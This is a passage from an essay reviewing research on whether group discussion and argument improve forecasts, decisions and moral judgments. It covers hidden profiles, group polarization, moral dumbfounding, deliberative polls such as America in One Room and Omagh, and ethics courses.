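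Argument may not explain all of the teams' success. The teams were also taught to keep high standards of evidence and criticise one another constructively, and their members shared news articles. People who wrote more comments forecast better, but keen forecasters might both comment more and read more. Team members could also all make the same mistake. One question asked whether a clash with government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. After a Chinese fisherman fatally stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer that December, trained teams averaged a very poor score of 1.44, worse than the 1.31 of untrained individuals. One surprise is weak evidence about a method, but even extensive discussion was unlikely to prevent this kind of error.

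Forecasters eventually find out what happened, so they can learn whose arguments to take seriously. A hospital committee deciding who should get a kidney may later learn how long the patient lived, but it will never learn whether it was right to prioritize expected years of life over time on the waiting list.

In *Reasoning Is for Arguing* (2012), Mercier and the political scientist Landemore admit that it is generally hard to separate the effect of arguments from the effect of shared information. Everyone working on a logic problem has the same facts, so shared information can't explain why groups do better, but it might when the task is an estimate or a political question. They describe an experiment by Sniezek and Henry in which groups of three estimated how many Americans die of various causes. Nearly a third of the groups did better than their best member, and many of the more accurate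 answers lay outside the range of the members' original guesses. These groups can't have simply copied their best member's answer, but they could have combined different pieces of information, with or without much argument.

### When groups miss what only one member knows

Groups are often bad at pooling what they know when each member knows something the others don't. If groups do well by pooling knowledge, discussion should be especially useful in these cases.

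Suppose three people have to choose between two job candidates, Lena and Omar. All three know the same three points in Lena's favour, but the six points in Omar's favour are split among them, two each. Each member therefore knows more points for Lena, although the committee as a whole knows more for Omar. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. *Process gains in group decision making* describes hidden profiles as tasks on which groups have the potential to outperform individuals, since no member alone can see that Omar is better.

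Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles in a 2012 meta-analysis. *Quality of group decisions by board members* reports their finding that groups often fail to share information that only one member has. Groups also tend to stay with whatever most members preferred before the discussion.

Part of the reason is probability. If each member has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any point they know, a point that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 per cent, while a point that only one of them knows comes up half the time. Myside bias should make this worse. Everyone arrives preferring Lena, so they all look for reasons to hire her and have no motive to bring up Omar's strengths. In 2003 Van Swol, Savadori and Sniezek found that groups were more likely to switch to the better option when they didn't keep repeating what everyone already knew.

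The argumentative theory explains this failure quite well, since the committee members have nothing to argue about. It also suggests a remedy: create some disagreement. In an experiment in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the favoured option, made better decisions than groups that discussed freely. They also had more personal conflict, which might make a good decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller where the profile is more deeply hidden. An advocate who knows only two of Omar's six strengths can attack the case for Lena, but depends on the others to remember the rest.

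### Does discussion make people more extreme?

A group of people who already agree may also fail by becoming more extreme. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this "the law of group polarization" in 2002 and considered it a serious problem for anyone who hopes discussion will improve democracy. In his examples, moderately feminist women become more strongly feminist after talking to one another, and French citizens become more critical of the United States.

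Landemore and Mercier (2012), in *Talking It Out With Others vs. Deliberation Within*, set out the two causes that Sunstein proposes. People want the other members to think well of them, so they shift towards what seems to be the group's dominant view. They also hear a lopsided set of arguments. Imagine five people who mildly favour a new tax, each for two reasons that the others haven't thought of. After talking, all five may know ten reasons for the tax and none against it. Each has heard eight new arguments and might reasonably become more confident, without noticing that nobody was looking for arguments on the other side. Sunstein concludes that a group may do far worse by talking than by taking the median of its members' original opinions.

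Mercier and Landemore accept that this happens and say that the argumentative theory predicts it. They think it happens almost only when the members agree from the start, or when dissenters keep quiet or go unheard. In laboratory experiments, members of groups with mixed opinions tend to move closer together. They also cite a 2003 study by Hansen in which people received new information about a political issue. When participants discussed it with family and friends, they learned more facts that supported their own position. During a weekend of organised discussion with people who held other views, they learned more facts that supported the opposing side.

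So far the dispute is mostly about emphasis, since Sunstein's own examples all involve people who lean the same way. But Landemore and Mercier go further and say that talk among like-minded people who never weigh opposing arguments isn't deliberation, so its failures don't count against deliberation. Sunstein had anticipated this objection, and replied that even people who broadly agree have somewhat different perspectives and exchange opinions, and that the results can still harm them and society. The definition is reasonable enough, but it leaves open how often real discussions meet it. Mercier and Landemore think that people who agree have little reason to argue and mostly do so because a psychologist or a judge has told them to. Hansen's results fit poorly with this, because a conversation with family and friends is about as ordinary as political discussion gets, and it favoured what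 people already believed.

Landemore and Mercier also argue that polarization is no reason to prefer private thought, since a person alone has an even narrower set of arguments to draw on. Psychologists have found that people's attitudes often become more extreme when they just think about something by themselves. This is a good objection to recommending solitary reflection, but it doesn't apply to Sunstein's other proposal, because taking the median of people's existing opinions requires no further thinking.

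The Buenos Aires experiment complicates Sunstein's case in a different way. Navajas and colleagues liken the widening gap between their groups to group polarization, yet discussion made the answers more accurate. If nearly everyone's guess is too low, a group that moves beyond its members' original guesses may be moving towards the truth, so polarization is not in itself a sign of error. But the researchers could tell that their groups had improved only because they knew the right answers. If a group that opposes the death penalty comes to oppose it more strongly, no one can tell from the size of the shift whether the members have seen something important or merely encouraged one another.

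Mercier and Landemore suggest that a group vote before it starts talking. If everyone agrees, the members can skip the discussion, which saves effort and avoids the risk of polarization. This would be poor advice for the committee choosing between Lena and Omar, because all three members would vote for Lena and none would learn about the other four points in Omar's favour. Mercier and Landemore's alternative suggestion, to appoint a devil's advocate, would serve that committee better.

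## Experiments on moral arguments and moral discussion

Suppose that after an hour's discussion, a member of the hospital committee switches from favouring the patient who has waited longest for the kidney to favouring the one who would gain the most years of life. A researcher can record that she changed her mind, whether the other members now agree with her and how sure she feels, but can't tell from these observations whether her new view is better than her old one.

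In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, a chapter of *The Enigma of Reason*, Mercier and Sperber say that researchers have no clear moral benchmark for testing whether argument leads to better moral beliefs. They think this is true by definition, because with such a benchmark there would be no reason to argue. That isn't quite right, since the four-card problem has a clear answer and people still argue about it because they don't know what it is. Researchers do know the answer to that problem, but they have no answer key for moral questions and may disagree with one another for the same reasons as the people they are studying.

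Every experiment on moral argument therefore measures a proxy for improvement, such as a change of mind, agreement within a group, confidence, closeness to what adults believe, or a preference for one kind of moral reasoning. Most of these can occur without improvement. A group can agree on a worse view than its members started with, and people can become more confident in a mistaken view.

### Haidt and moral dumbfounding

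In "The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail" (2001), Jonathan Haidt argued that people mostly reach moral judgments by intuition and then use reasoning to justify them. His best-known example is a story about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who have sex once while travelling in France. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards.

Most of the people Haidt and his colleagues interviewed said this was wrong. They gave nine reasons each, on average, and the interviewer had an answer to every one. For example, if they said that any children might have birth defects, the interviewer replied that there would be no children, and if they said that other people would shun the couple, the interviewer replied that nobody would find out. Most people stuck to their judgment even after running out of reasons, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding.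 Haidt thinks it is a mistake to expect to change an opponent's mind by refuting their reasons, and he compares it to trying to make a dog happy by wagging its tail for it.

The proxy for good reasoning in these interviews is whether people give up a judgment they can no longer defend. Critics question whether people had run out of reasons. The participants may have doubted that the couple would come to no harm, or they may have thought it wrong to take the risk, just as we blame a driver who races through a red light and hits nobody. Matthew Stanley and colleagues (2019) found that the likelihood of harm did affect many people's judgments about taboo acts of this kind.

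In 2015, Royzman, Kim and Leeman excluded everyone who agreed that the act might cause harm or that breaking a moral norm is wrong in itself, and hardly any dumbfounding remained. *Reasons or rationalizations* disputes this method because endorsing a reason is not the same as having it. The objection seems fair, especially if myside bias is real, because someone who has just lost nine arguments will probably agree with any reason a researcher offers for her side, including one that played no part in her judgment.

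Mercier and Sperber accept much of Haidt's account of how people justify themselves, since it is what they would expect of biased and lazy reasoners. They disagree with him about listeners, whom they expect to give good arguments some weight. In *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, they say it can be rational to resist an argument you can't answer, because some sound intuitions are hard to put into words. They also suspect that most moral beliefs are more open to argument than gut feelings about incest. Both points are plausible, but they make the theory harder to test, because it is now consistent with the results whether or not people give way to an argument.

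The disagreement is narrower than the dog metaphor suggests. *Are good reasoners more incest-friendly?* notes that Haidt's model gives considerable weight to reasoning between people and to direct social pressure. Haidt mainly doubts that people can do much to change their own first impressions by private reflection.

People sometimes behave better when they have no excuse, even in private. In the 1970s Melvin Snyder and his colleagues asked students to evaluate old comedies playing on two television screens. Someone was already sitting in front of each screen, and one of the two wore heavy metal braces. When the screens showed different films, students preferred whichever film let them sit away from the person with the disability. When both screens showed the same film, students were much less likely to avoid that person, presumably because they could no longer claim to be choosing a film.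 The experiment uses considerate behaviour as a stand-in for good moral judgment, and few would dispute that such behaviour is good. Nobody argued with these students, but the result gives some reason to think that a critic who removes a bad excuse can do some good.

### Reading arguments about moral questions

In 2012 Paxton, Ungar and Greene used the story of Julie and Mark to test whether people respond to the quality of an argument. Some read a strong argument in the couple's defence, that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects and has no bearing on a couple who use contraception. Others read a weak argument, that there would be more love in the world. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when people had extra time to reflect.

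This study uses sensitivity to argument quality as a stand-in for better moral judgment, and the researchers decided which argument was stronger. That is reasonable when the two arguments differ so much in quality. But someone who thinks that incest damages the relationship between a brother and sister could read both carefully and find that neither addresses her concern.

The result also looks unreliable. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) reports two preregistered replications with Czech students (the researchers published their plans before collecting data). Prochazka (2020), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, describes data from a replication in which 347 students read a strong or weak argument and had no time or two minutes to think about it. Oktar, Lerner and colleagues (2023), in *Philosophy instruction changes views on moral controversies by decreasing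 reliance on intuition*, cite the 2022 article as evidence that intuition drives moral judgment. The replications therefore evidently gave the original finding little support.

Oktar and colleagues also suggest that psychologists may not have tested moral deliberation fairly. Many experiments last only minutes or hours and use artificial stories, but weighing a serious argument takes time and effort. They found that students taking a moral philosophy course changed their views more over a semester than other students did.

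Experiments with less exotic questions have also found little change. In *Reasons probably won't change your mind* (Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues, 2018), people chose between two options in a moral dilemma, read reasons for their choice, for the other option, or for both, and then chose again. Those who read only opposing reasons were more likely to switch than those who read only supporting ones, but the difference was consistently small. Most people kept their original choice, whichever reasons they read. People also rated the reasons for their own choice more favourably.

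In *Resistance to Position Change, Motivated Reasoning, and Polarization* (2019), Stanley, Henne and colleagues, much of the same team, then used nearly the same procedure with 3,001 Americans and five policy questions, including fracking, animal testing and drone strikes. They avoided the most familiar controversies so that fewer people would arrive with settled opinions. Of the 1,000 people who read eight reasons for each side, 85 (8.5 per cent) switched sides. Of the 2,001 who read eight reasons for one side only, 208 switched. About half of this second group had read reasons for the side they already favoured. Even if none of them switched, only about 21 per cent of the people who read eight opposing reasons did.

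For comparison, roughly four in ten people gave up a wrong answer to a logic problem after reading a single sound argument. But everyone who switched in those experiments was right to do so, whereas nobody knows how many people should have changed their minds about fracking. If the reasons on each side are about equally good, someone who reads all sixteen and keeps her position may have judged them well. Changing one's mind is therefore a poor measure of good reasoning unless we know which side has the better reasons.

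The ratings are harder to justify. Among people who read one side and kept their position, those who read supporting reasons rated them 1.78 points higher on a nine-point scale than those who read opposing reasons rated theirs. People who switched did not show this bias. The bias also appeared among people who said they had made their first choice for no reason, which counts against the explanation that people had already considered the issue and rightly concluded that their own side had the better reasons.

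People's moral judgments also change when nobody gives them an argument. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, gave 288 people six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save five people by causing the death of one, and asked the same questions again six to eight days later. On a seven-point scale, 49 per cent of the ratings had changed, and 14 per cent had reversed, crossing from one side of the midpoint to the other. For the least stable dilemma, 20 per cent had reversed.

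Some of these people may have thought about the dilemmas during the week or discussed them with friends. But the proportion of reversals was larger than the proportion of people who switched after reading sixteen reasons about public policy. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the questions, scales and time intervals were different, but they are a good reason to include a comparison group that hears no argument in any study that counts changes of mind, particularly if the study lasts for days.

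### Children and moral development

Studies with children partly get around the lack of a benchmark, because nearly all adults agree on some moral questions that children find difficult. Patrick Leman and Gerard Duveen repeated an experiment in which Jean Piaget told children two stories and asked which boy was naughtier. In one, John opens the dining-room door and smashes six cups that he couldn't have known were behind it. In the other, David climbs on a chair to get some sweets while his mother is out, and knocks over and breaks one cup.

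Most of the nine-year-olds said John was naughtier than David. Leman and Duveen then paired children who disagreed and had them talk it over. According to *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, these pairs were five times more likely to end up thinking David was naughtier.

Agreement with adults is a convincing stand-in for correctness here, since hardly anyone would defend blaming John for an accident he couldn't have foreseen. This is the best evidence from these experiments that discussion can improve a moral judgment. But the question is quite close to the intellective end of Laughlin's continuum. The children know all the facts and presumably share some idea of what it is to be naughty. A child who has understood the point can say that John didn't know the cups were there, much as someone who has solved the card problem can point to the 7. The experiment doesn't show what happens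 when people disagree about a question that also divides adults.

Agreement with adults also measures moral improvement only to the extent that the adults' own judgments are good. If every adult in a society thought it proper to beat servants, children who talked each other into that view would count as having improved.

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg tried to measure moral development by scoring the kind of reasons people gave, so that he didn't first have to decide which answers are right. In his most famous dilemma, a man called Heinz can save his dying wife only by stealing a drug he can't afford. Someone who says Heinz shouldn't steal because he would go to prison gets a low score, while someone who appeals to a right to life, or to laws that everyone depends on, gets a higher one. Two people can therefore disagree about what Heinz should do and still be at the same stage of moral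 development.

In 1975 Moshe Blatt and Kohlberg reported that schoolchildren who discussed dilemmas in class tended to move up these stages. In 1985 Schlaefli, Rest and Thoma combined 55 studies of moral education and found that programmes based on discussing dilemmas produced modest gains, though programmes shorter than about three weeks had little effect. These findings are some of the more encouraging evidence for moral discussion, and they suggest that Oktar and colleagues are right to criticise very short experiments.

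Experiments that use Kohlberg's stages measure moral judgment by the stage of the reasons a person gives, so a gain counts as an improvement only if Kohlberg ranked the stages correctly. Carol Gilligan objected that he undervalued care for particular people compared with abstract principles of justice. Pupils who hear more sophisticated reasons may also learn to repeat them without changing how they would decide.

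Some of the tests are rather unreliable too. Researchers can check a test's reliability by giving it to the same people twice and correlating their scores, where 1 means everyone kept the same position relative to the others. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite a correlation of only 0.44 for Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, compared with 0.72 for a later test in the same tradition. With the less reliable test, researchers can infer little about a single pupil from a rise in their score, but they can still learn something from the average difference between a class that held discussions and one that didn't.

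### Agreement among adults

Mercier was optimistic about discussion among adults, writing in a 2011 article in *Mind & Society* that groups can converge on better moral judgments. *The power of moral arguments* (Mercier, Castelain and colleagues, 2017) reports three studies that measured whether moral judgments changed, as a stand-in for whether they improved. In the first, arguments changed people's minds even about some emotionally charged questions. The other two studies tested discussion and found no consistent effect.

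These results deserve some weight because the researchers expected discussion to work. But a lack of consistent change doesn't show that discussion is useless. Changes in opposite directions may have cancelled out, as they could have in the French experiment with the lost finger and the earthworms.

In *Reaching Consensus in Polarized Moral Debates*, Navajas, Álvarez Heduan and colleagues (2019) used agreement as a stand-in for better moral judgment. They adapted their Buenos Aires experiment on estimates to moral controversies, such as abortion after 20 weeks of pregnancy. They ran two studies with live crowds in two countries, with 3,288 people in the first study and 582 in the second. Each person rated how acceptable an action was, from 0 to 10, and how confident they were. People then formed groups of three, discussed each case for up to two minutes and wrote down a shared rating if they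 could agree on one. Finally, everyone gave a new rating alone.

Opinions were polarized. Depending on the case, between 34 and 56 per cent of people gave an initial rating of 0 or 10. Groups agreed more often when their members' initial ratings were closer together. They also agreed more often when the member in the middle was confident and the person most opposed to the action was unsure. The researchers call confident moderates "confident grays". Such people aren't especially rare, since 29 per cent of those who gave a rating of exactly 5 put their confidence at 8 or higher.

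Navajas and colleagues think these moderates acted as mediators who could take both sides seriously. The member in the middle had more influence on the group's rating than either of the others, and more than simple averaging would give. In groups that agreed, each extreme member's original rating also influenced the other's final private rating. The researchers found no such influence in groups that failed to agree, or in imaginary groups assembled from 98 people who had rated the cases twice without talking to anyone. Agreement therefore seems to have involved some change in private opinion, as well as a compromise on the group's rating.

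But the researchers didn't choose which groups would contain a confident moderate. Groups that reached agreement may have differed from the others in ways nobody measured, such as how patient or accommodating their members were. The results would also look similar if unsure people gave way to whoever held a view between theirs and the opposite extreme, without hearing a good argument.

The same experiment bears on Sunstein's worry about polarization. The group's average opinion became more extreme in 41.1 per cent of the debates, became less extreme in 42.5 per cent, and stayed equally extreme in the rest. Moves towards the middle were larger, at 1.49 points on average compared with 1.11, but the average shift across all debates was only about 0.2 points towards the middle. These results are compatible with Mercier and Landemore's claim that members of mixed groups tend to move closer together,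 but a group can do that and still become more extreme. For example, if three people start at 0, 9 and 10 and all settle on 9, their average moves from 6.3 to 9, which is further from the middle.

Even a compromise is hard to interpret. Two people who settle on 5 may have learned from each other, or one may have given up a correct view to end a two-minute conversation politely.

### More confidence after moral discussion

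Some philosophers think that you should become less confident in a moral judgment, such as that it is wrong to edit the genes of human embryos, when you learn that someone as careful and well informed as you disagrees. This is called the conciliatory view, and others defend a steadfast view, on which you may stay as confident as you were. In *Moral Discourse Boosts Confidence in Moral Judgments*, Heinzelmann, Höltgen and Tran (2021) found that people actually became more confident in their moral judgments after discussing them.

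In one study, German teenagers attended one of two weekend workshops. Seventeen attended one on the ethics of genetic technology, where they heard expert presentations, collected arguments for and against, and discussed them in small groups. Another 16 attended one on project management. Before and after the workshops, all of them answered 35 moral and 12 factual questions and rated their confidence in each answer.

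| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Moral answers, ethics workshop | 71.1% | 80.1% |
| Moral answers, project management | 68.4% | 69.9% |
| Factual answers, ethics workshop | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| False factual answers, ethics workshop | 42.6% | 68.5% |

The results on the factual questions show that confidence is a poor measure of improvement. The students in the ethics workshop did learn something, since their false beliefs decreased relative to those of the other students. But they also became much more confident about the answers they got wrong, and by the end they were nearly as sure of their false answers as of their factual answers in general. If their confidence was such a weak guide to whether they were right about the facts, their greater confidence about morality is very weak evidence that they had come closer to the truth.

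Their moral views also became more extreme. The proportion of answers at either end of the six-point scale rose from 19 to 26 per cent. The researchers think becoming more extreme may have made the students more confident, since the two were correlated, but they can't rule out the reverse.

The study is small, and the students chose their own workshops. The researchers analysed each answer separately, which gave them more than 500 pairs of moral answers from only 17 students and makes the result look more certain than it is. Since the workshop combined teaching with discussion, the students may have become more confident because they felt they had gained some expertise. Still, Oktar and colleagues found something similar in their philosophy course, where greater reliance on deliberation was associated with greater confidence but not with changes of view.

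### Are groups more utilitarian?

Anita Keshmirian, Ophelia Deroy and Bahador Bahrami studied which kind of moral judgment groups prefer. They gave groups of four or five people a series of dilemmas in which a character breaks a moral rule to benefit the greatest number of people. Psychologists call it utilitarian to approve of the character's decision and deontological to reject it because it breaks the rule. The members first judged each case privately, then agreed on a judgment together, then judged it privately again.

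Keshmirian's *Moral Decisions in (and for) Groups* (2021) includes two experiments, one with people talking face to face and one online. The groups gave more utilitarian answers than their members had given alone, but the members' private judgments did not change. According to the highlights of the published article, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Many heads are more utilitarian than one* (2021), people consented to a group judgment that they did not necessarily accept themselves. They also felt less stressed after answering as a group. People may find it easier to approve of something unpleasant in company, in which case the groups' answers are weak evidence of whose arguments were better.

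A preference for the utilitarian answer stands in for better moral judgment here, and whether it counts as an improvement depends on your moral theory. A utilitarian would say the groups judged better than their members, but a follower of Kant might well say they judged worse.

One way to avoid this dispute might be to show that people become more utilitarian when they think more carefully. Paxton, Ungar and Greene reported a similar result in another experiment in their 2012 article, in which people gave more utilitarian answers if they had first worked through trick questions such as the bat-and-ball problem. But FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two failed replications of the article, at least one of which concerned this experiment.

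Thinking about reasons may even have the opposite effect. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, researchers prompted people to think about the reasons for their choices in moral dilemmas. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, reports that this made people more sensitive to moral norms but no more or less sensitive to consequences. So we can't treat utilitarian answers as a sign of careful thought.

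It is also hard to know why groups give more utilitarian answers than individuals. Someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five may care little about the four extra lives, care a great deal about the rule against killing, or just dislike taking drastic action. *Moral-dilemma judgments by individuals and groups* uses a computational model to separate these possibilities. Groups were more sensitive to consequences than individuals, but just as sensitive to moral norms and just as reluctant to act. On this evidence, discussion draws people's attention to outcomes without making them care less about rules, which seems closer to what one would want from it.

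Other researchers have not found the utilitarian shift. In *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas*, a study of what the researchers call an interdependent culture, 119 people gave utilitarian answers 52.9 per cent of the time when they relied on intuition, 43.7 per cent after deliberating and 37.0 per cent after discussing the cases in groups. This change is in the opposite direction from the one Keshmirian and her colleagues found, though the same people answered in all three conditions, so some of the decline may come from facing the same dilemma again.

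Germar, in *Compromising on Moral Issues*, proposes a different account, in which groups agree on the least common denominator. In two preregistered studies, people judged ten dilemmas alone, then in groups, then alone again. They said whether the utilitarian and deontological options were each morally acceptable, and whether each was morally required. Groups rated both options as more acceptable and less required than individuals had, and they did not become more utilitarian. If one member thinks you must sacrifice one person to save five and another thinks you must not, both may be willing to say that either choice is acceptable.

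This might explain the earlier result. Keshmirian and her colleagues asked whether the utilitarian decision was acceptable. A group that was becoming more permissive about both options would say yes more often, and so would look more utilitarian. To tell whether a group has become more utilitarian or just more permissive, researchers also have to ask about the other option, as Germar did.

The two teams also disagree about what happens after the discussion. In Keshmirian's experiments people went back to their own opinions, but Germar found that group judgments tended to move towards the majority view and that members' later private judgments changed too. If members do come to believe what their group decided, it matters a great deal whether they were following the better argument or the majority. The shift Germar found is what one would expect if they were following the majority.

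## Moral argument in public life: polls, classrooms and the abolition of the slave trade

Most laboratory discussions of moral cases last only a few minutes. People might change their views more, or for better reasons, if they had a weekend, a university term or twenty years of public campaigning. But longer arguments are harder to study, because participants also read, listen to experts and follow the news, and any of these could change their minds.

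### Deliberative polls

The political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin have run dozens of deliberative polls, which aim to find out what people would think if they knew more and had considered the question properly, whereas an ordinary poll records what they think now. The organisers interview a random sample of the public and invite them to an event that usually lasts a weekend. An advisory committee whose members hold opposing views checks the briefing papers for balance. Participants discuss the issues in small groups with a trained moderator and question panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end they answer the original questions again in private. The groups don't vote or try to reach a consensus, which should reduce the pressure to agree with the majority.

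One of the largest recent polls, America in One Room, took place in Dallas in September 2019. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, report that 523 registered voters completed it, in groups of about 13. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions without attending. Everyone rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). On 26 of these, Democrats and Republicans began far apart, with at least 15 per cent of each party at opposite ends of the scale. The average ratings for four of the 26 were:

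| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.1 | 4.7 |
| Keep protecting people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.7 | 9.3 | 4.6 | 6.1 |
| Require zero-emission cars, trucks and buses | 6.9 | 6.1 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The parties moved closer together on the first three and slightly further apart on the fourth. Republicans who had started at 10 on refugees averaged 6.5 afterwards. Anyone who starts at 10 can only move down, so some of that drop would probably appear in any second survey. But the control group's answers to the immigration questions hardly changed, and nearly all the shifts on those questions remained significant after the researchers allowed for the controls.

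The changes were therefore real and often large, and in Dallas they were mostly the opposite of what one would expect from group polarization. It is harder to say whether they were improvements. On refugees, the gap closed because Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats, even though Democrats moved further from the middle. Someone who thinks America should admit fewer refugees would say that both parties ended up with worse views. Fishkin and colleagues offer the method as a way to learn what the public wants when it has good information, and don't claim that the participants found the right answers. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used the method in *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, consulting 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, again with control groups.

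### What happened in Omagh

Mercier and Sperber's own example is a much smaller poll in Omagh, a town in Northern Ireland where a bomb killed 29 people in 1998. In January 2007, parents there spent a day discussing the future of local schools, including whether Catholic and Protestant children should share classrooms. According to *Reasoning about Moral and Political Topics*, the participants learned a lot, changed their minds on several points, and found one another more trustworthy and more open to reason than they had expected.

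A working paper on the same poll, *How Can You Think That?* (2013), contains more mixed results. Of the 568 parents the organisers had interviewed, 124 attended. Afterwards they could list over 35 per cent more arguments about the schools than a control group of 150, and they had learned arguments against their own opinions as well as for them. Participants randomly placed in groups with more varied opinions could list more arguments than the rest, as the argumentative theory would predict. A month later participants had forgotten some arguments, though they still knew more than the control group.

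But the participants' attitudes changed significantly on only one of the four policies the researchers examined this way, and there was no evidence that the arguments they had learned caused that change. Catholics and Protestants had also held fairly similar views on the policies from the start, so the Omagh poll is weak evidence that argument can resolve a moral disagreement between the two communities. It is good evidence that people in a bitterly divided town can discuss a sensitive subject calmly and learn from it.

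A more recent study, *Beyond Polarization* (2026), links changes of opinion after deliberation to the uptake of well-reasoned arguments. This is more encouraging, but it is a correlation, and people who are already changing their minds may be readier to accept arguments for their new view.

Ian O'Flynn, who helped run the Omagh poll, concedes in *Deliberative Polling* that deliberative polls "create a public that has never existed and probably never will exist". Few political arguments outside these events have a moderator, balanced briefing papers and a panel of experts.

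### Talk or briefing papers?

The control group in Dallas received no briefing papers and took part in no discussions, so the comparison can't be used to determine whether the papers or the discussions changed people's minds. If the papers caused most of the change, deliberative polls are evidence for giving people information and provide little evidence about the effects of argument.

Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, tried to separate the two in a 2002 poll of 133 people from the New Haven area. Participants considered two local issues, whether to expand the airport and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. Everyone received the same briefing papers on both. The researchers randomly chose half of the small groups to discuss the airport first and the other half to discuss tax revenue first, and surveyed everyone after the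 first session. By then, all the participants had been able to read the papers and expected to discuss both issues, but each half had formally discussed only one.

The discussions accounted for most of the change on tax revenue but much less of it on the airport. J-PAL's *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States* attributes the difference to the airport's prominence, since people had already heard and talked a good deal about it. If this is right, deliberative polls may change people's minds least on the moral controversies they know best. But the study covered only two issues, which differed in many other ways. Each session also combined discussion among the participants with questions to experts, so even this careful design can't isolate the effect of ordinary people arguing with one another.

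A nationwide experiment in Tanzania gave a clearer result. Deliberation had a significant effect on people's views, but information alone did not (Birdsall, Fishkin and colleagues, 2017, *How should Tanzania use its natural gas?*).

In *Testing the Benefits of Public Deliberation*, Minozzi, Kennedy and colleagues (2023) compared discussion with guided solitary thinking, the comparison that matters most for the argumentative theory. They recruited constituents of two US senators to consider immigration reform. One group of 198 people discussed it in moderated online chats. Another 102 worked alone through a questionnaire that made them watch the same videos and weigh the same trade-offs. A control group of 102 had access to the same material but could skip it.

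The researchers then asked 41 questions on topics including satisfaction with the session, knowledge, emotions and trust in government. Discussion raised scores by an average of 5.8 percentage points compared with the control group, and guided solitary thought raised them by 3.3. The advantage of discussion was clearest in how much people liked the session, how enthusiastic they felt about the issue and how far they thought they had changed their minds. On a factual quiz, solitary thinkers gained 7 points and those in discussions gained 4, a difference that could be due to chance. The discussions lasted 45 minutes to an hour, while the solitary task took 10 to 20 minutes, so some of the benefit of discussion may have come from the extra time.

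Mercier and Landemore acknowledge in a footnote to their 2012 article that nobody had yet proved that deliberation, rather than information, improves people's attitudes. They add that people may read briefing papers more carefully when they expect to discuss them. This is plausible, and it would mean that expecting a discussion helps even before the discussion begins. The New Haven experiment would not detect this effect, because both halves of the sample expected to discuss both issues.

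### Teaching ethics

Deliberative polls rely on what people say they think, but researchers at a university can sometimes observe what students do. In *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, Kumar and May describe an experiment in which the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer randomly assigned students in an ethics class to study an argument for vegetarianism or one for giving to charity. The argument for vegetarianism was that it is wrong to cause pain without a good enough reason, and that eating meat from factory farms violates this principle. The researchers then tracked what the students bought to eat on campus.

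Over the following weeks, the students who had studied the argument for vegetarianism bought slightly more meatless meals than the others. This is unusually good evidence that a moral argument can change behaviour, because students couldn't produce the difference just by saying what the researchers wanted to hear. Both groups had studied a moral argument, so a general interest in ethics can't explain it either. The same three researchers published a replication in 2023. These findings don't settle whether the students were right to be persuaded, and philosophers still dispute the argument.

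Years of studying moral arguments don't seem to make people better behaved in general. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues have found that professors of ethics are no more likely than other academics to vote, return library books or answer students' emails, although eating meat seems to be an exception. Mercier and Sperber take this as evidence that moral reflection does little to improve conduct. Kumar and May reply that ethicists mostly study questions of public policy, such as abortion and capital punishment, and that whether they return library books is little evidence of whether argument has shaped their views on those questions.

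Research on ethics courses as a whole looks more favourable. Oktar and colleagues cite a 2017 meta-analysis in which Watts and colleagues combined 150 studies of science ethics courses and found an overall effect of d = 0.48, where d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average student with the training would outscore about 68 per cent of those without it. An earlier meta-analysis of 38 studies of business ethics courses found a smaller effect of 0.29.

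The outcomes were whether students noticed ethical issues, how reflectively they responded to dilemmas, and whether they made the judgments their field considers appropriate. A course might teach that researchers shouldn't run a study without approval from an ethics board. The profession has already settled questions like that, so a teacher can mark the answers. Students improved by their profession's standards, but we can infer little from this about how people fare on questions that experts disagree about.

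Oktar and colleagues studied a moral philosophy course that did deal with open questions. They asked 137 Princeton students on the course and 62 other students about 14 controversies, including euthanasia and reparations for slavery, at the start and end of the semester. The class ran out of time to cover two of these, seatbelt laws and vaccine mandates, and the students' views on those didn't change. On the other 12, the philosophy students' answers moved 0.26 points more on a seven-point scale than the other students' did. This suggests that students changed their views because of specific readings and discussions, not just because they were growing older or more thoughtful.

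Students who came to rely less on intuition were the most likely to change their views. The researchers suggest that arguments may work mainly by making people doubt their first reaction. But the students had chosen their own courses, and the researchers measured how much each view changed, not whether it improved.

### Which opinions gain ground over decades

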